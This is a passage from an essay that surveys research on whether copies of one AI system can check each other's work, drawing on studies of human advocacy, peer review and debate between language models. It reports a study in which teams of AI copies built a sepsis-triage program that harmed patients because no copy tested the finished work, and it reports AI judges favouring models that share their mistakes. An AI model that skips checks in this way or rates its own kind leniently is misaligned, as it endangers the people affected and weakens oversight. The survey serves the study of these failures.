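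Having fewer connections between researchers helps only when the question is hard. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with success rates of up to 70% for the better option and groups of up to 100. Fewer connections helped only when there were few researchers, small batches of data and little difference between the options. Otherwise, having fewer connections just slowed learning. An operator could get the same benefit on hard questions by splitting copies into isolated teams, but only if the teams collect their own data.

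### One neutral investigator or two partisans

Courts and governments often hire people to argue for one side. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers an explanation that doesn't require the two sides to think differently. In the model, as summarised in *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), an employer can verify the decision more easily than the information an investigator found, so pay has to depend on the decision.

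Suppose a minister can expand a port, close it or leave it alone. For $1,000 of effort, an investigator has a 40% chance of finding strong evidence for expansion. Another $1,000 of effort gives a separate 40% chance of finding strong evidence for closure. If only one kind of evidence turns up, the minister acts on it. If both kinds or neither turn up, she leaves the port alone.

First suppose she hires one neutral investigator and pays him a bonus if she changes the port. Looking for one kind of evidence gives him a 40% chance of the bonus. Looking for both gives him 48%, because he may find both, and they would cancel out. The second search takes $1,000 of effort and adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12,500 to make that search worthwhile. The minister would then pay $6,000 on average for $2,000 of work. She can't solve this by also paying him when she leaves the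 port alone, since he could then earn money by finding nothing.

Now suppose the minister hires two partisans, one paid only if the port expands and the other only if it closes. When both search, each has a 24% chance of winning. A bonus of $4,167 is enough to persuade each to search, and the minister pays $2,000 on average, which is what the work costs. If the chance of finding each kind of evidence were 50% or more, no bonus would persuade a single investigator to look for both.

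Partisans can lose their motivation too. If the advocate for expansion finds evidence early, the advocate for closure can at best achieve a draw and may stop looking. Beniers and colleagues show that the minister can avoid this more cheaply by having the two take turns and basing the second one's pay on what the first found. Many governments work this way, with one ministry requesting money before the finance ministry looks for cuts.

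Later work partly supports the theory. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model and finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. *Information gatekeepers* reports a laboratory test in which people who paid for evidence to influence a decision behaved much as theory predicted, with mistakes in about 15% of cases. The theory also predicts that if evidence becomes more expensive for one side, that side collects less and its opponent collects more. Opposed interests may therefore correct errors poorly when one side is much richer.

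In 1973 Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker had law students investigate a case either as partisans or for a neutral court. The partisans searched harder mainly when the early evidence went against their client. The extra searching can uncover facts that a neutral investigator would miss, but it can also make a lopsided case look balanced.

A copy of an AI system does not need a bonus to run a second search. If it reliably follows its instructions, one copy told to look for evidence for both sides should do as well as two partisans. But copies do not always check their work thoroughly, and people also have trouble being fair to both sides for reasons unrelated to pay.

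### Why other people's arguments are easier to fault

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved for persuading others and judging their arguments. On their account, people are lazy and biased when they produce arguments but more demanding when they evaluate someone else's. People therefore reason badly alone but can reason well together when they disagree.

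Results on a logic puzzle fit this view. The puzzle asks which of four cards someone must turn over to test a rule. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of students solved it alone, while 75% of groups of five or six did. If groups had succeeded only when a member could solve it alone, about 40% would have succeeded. Discussion evidently helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

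These students had different minds as well as different opinions. In 2016 Emmanuel Trouche, Mercier and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They had people solve reasoning problems and explain their answers, then judge explanations that supposedly came from others, one of which was actually their own. Among people who did not notice this, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected their own argument, and they were more likely to reject it when it was wrong.

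Here people were judging their own arguments, so finding the flaw did not require a different mind. They could see it once they stopped treating the argument as theirs. But many also rejected their own good arguments, and the puzzles were simple enough for most people to understand on a second look.

### Sincere critics, assigned critics and paid critics

In two studies, assigning someone to play devil's advocate helped groups less than real disagreement did. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played one of three versions of devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than any of the others. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement also did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking only for information that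 supported their first choice.

These experiments suggest that sincere disagreement helps more than assigned disagreement, but they don't show that the dissenters had different ways of thinking, since two people with the same training can sincerely disagree. The assigned critics also had nothing to gain from winning, unlike a lawyer or a short seller. They may have been less effective because listeners discount objections from someone they know was told to object. If so, copies of one AI system might avoid the problem, because an operator doesn't have to tell them which objections are sincere.

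Even a critic with a different mind can miss most errors. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues planted nine major errors in each paper they sent to 607 reviewers for a medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper and about three in the last. Training made little difference.

If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of finding each error, three reviewers would together find 64% of them. The real figure was probably lower, because reviewers found some errors much more often than others. The error they found most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, and most of the reviewers who did not recommend rejection missed even that. Reviewers usually receive no pay and little credit for finding a mistake, so they may not have looked very hard. But no group was offered a reward to test this, and some reviewers may not have recognised the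 errors however long they looked.

Corporate fraud gives better evidence about rewards. In a 2010 paper, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 American cases. People who report fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers, and this applies to much of health care. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries where such rewards were not available. The industries differ in other ways, but the gap is large, and nothing suggests that health care workers think more diversely than other workers. These employees could already see the fraud, and the money gave them a reason to report it.

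### Debates between copies

Developers can instruct copies of one model to take opposing roles. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a model defend different answers to a question about a story. The judge could not read the story but could see quotations from it that software had checked against the text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time with the debate and 48% without it.

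So identical debaters can help a judge who knows less than they do. But the copies had read the story, and their model could often have answered correctly without a debate. Opposing roles brought out what the model already knew. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on a wider range of tasks that year and found that it helped less consistently when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

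In other experiments the copies cooperate. Each answers a question, reads the others' answers and revises its own. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues found that three instances of ChatGPT debating this way solved 85% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 77% for one instance. Jie Huang and colleagues soon pointed out that the debate also used more answers than the single instance did. With nine answers in each case, debate solved 83% of the problems and a majority vote solved 88%.

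Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after testing several kinds of questions. Voting accounted for most of the gain. In their mathematical model, copies talk one another out of correct answers about as much as into them, so discussion alone does not change the expected chance that an agent is right. The puzzle-solving students did much better, perhaps because people can recognise a good argument for an answer they did not think of. The 2026 experiment in which debate corrected people's judgments found no such benefit for weaker AI models.

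Discussion between AI models may be more useful when the models differ than when they are copies. In 2025 Hangfan Zhang and colleagues compared five debate methods on nine sets of questions and found that the methods often did no better than one model working alone or taking a vote among its own answers. Results improved when the debaters ran on different models.

But Wenzhe Li and colleagues found the same year that quality could matter more than variety. They had one model combine several draft answers into a final one. On a test of how well models follow instructions, results were 6.6 percentage points better when all the drafts came from the single best model than when they came from a mixture of models. Mixing brought in weaker drafts, and the extra variety did not make up for them. Averaging human judges involves the same trade-off between quality and variety, with the best judge in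 place of copies of the best model.

### The same error under another name

Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) applies the idea of the Trouche experiment to language models. Tsui placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, then checked whether the model corrected them. The 14 models did not normally reason at length before answering. When they could correct an error in a user's message, they failed to correct the same error in their own answer 64.5% of the time on average.

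The models therefore had the knowledge to correct these errors but often did not use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference. Tsui suggests that the models had seen few examples of self-correction in training. Models trained to solve problems by trial and error showed little of this weakness. In such cases, a fresh copy that receives the work as somebody else's could provide the same benefit as a human colleague.

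Tsui chose the errors, though, and many of them were not mistakes the model would have made itself. The test is therefore a good way to measure the effect of a new role, but a poor way to find out whether copies share blind spots. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will probably accept that claim whether it comes from a user or from itself.

Copies may also overrate work that resembles their own. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that language models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A judge from another company can have the same bias if it makes similar mistakes to the model it is judging.

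### Who checks the finished product

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how copies of one model divide up a job. A manager and eight programmers built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Missing a case was fatal. The team had instructions to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500, so the budget covered treatment for only 14 of the 100 test patients. Because 28 of the 100 had sepsis, the team had to choose between safety and cost.

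The researchers compared these teams with a single copy that did the whole job, using each of five Anthropic models in turn. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single copy's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A model's results in one kind of team therefore did not reliably predict its results in another.

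An AI system read the records of the sepsis runs to find out what had gone wrong. In the teams, each programmer had completed its own part and left the whole to somebody else. Teams were less likely than single copies to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, and to fix it when they did notice. These three differences explained 84% of the safety gap, but much less on the news task.

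People can be less likely to act on a problem when they think others have noticed it too. In 1968 John Darley and Bibb Latané had students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it.

Copies reviewing one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, worked better. Across the five models, this raised the sepsis score by an average of 26 points over the ordinary team, slightly more than the single copy's 24-point advantage. The results were uneven for two models. Adding written safety requirements raised the average gain to 32 points and made it more reliable.

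The safety lead had the same weights as everyone else, so its success cannot have come from a different mind. It also had no opponent and no prize to win. It had a clear duty to check and the power to act on what it found, like the nurse who counts the instruments. But Srinivasan and colleagues used a single copy's behaviour as their standard, and most of their remedy was getting a team to do what one copy would have done anyway. They did not test mixed-model or human teams, so the experiment does not show whether the lead would have found a fault that the model tends to overlook.

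### What a rewarded critic cannot find

A developer can also train a critic by rewarding it directly for finding mistakes. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to insert bugs into computer programs, then trained a version of GPT-4 to point them out. On programs with errors an AI system had made by itself, raters preferred the trained critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The critic also reported some bugs that didn't exist. Training changed its weights, so it was no longer an exact copy of GPT-4. The training also depended on people who knew where the bugs were, and a developer cannot reward a model for finding errors that nobody involved can recognise.

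Without such help, a critic can make matters worse. Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati had GPT-4 propose solutions to number puzzles, colouring problems and planning tasks, then criticise them. Its performance fell sharply when it relied on its own criticism, because it rejected good solutions and accepted bad ones. Performance rose substantially when a reliable checking program judged the solutions instead. Most of that gain remained even when the program told GPT-4 to try again without explaining what was wrong.

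The circle mistake in the missile programs shows which errors a reward might help correct. Suppose one copy writes a program that uses the circle through all three points, and another copy earns a reward for every fault it finds. If the second copy can recognise the mistake but would not otherwise check for it, the reward may lead it to try three points that lie almost in a line and find that the circle is far too large. But if it also treats the circle through all three points as correct, it will work out the same wrong answer and approve the program. Doubling the reward won't correct that error, but a different model might catch it, as might a program that tries thousands of smaller circles.

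Human rivals have the same limit. Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have made any computer scientist famous, but even those who doubted it did not find the algorithm they needed to refute it.
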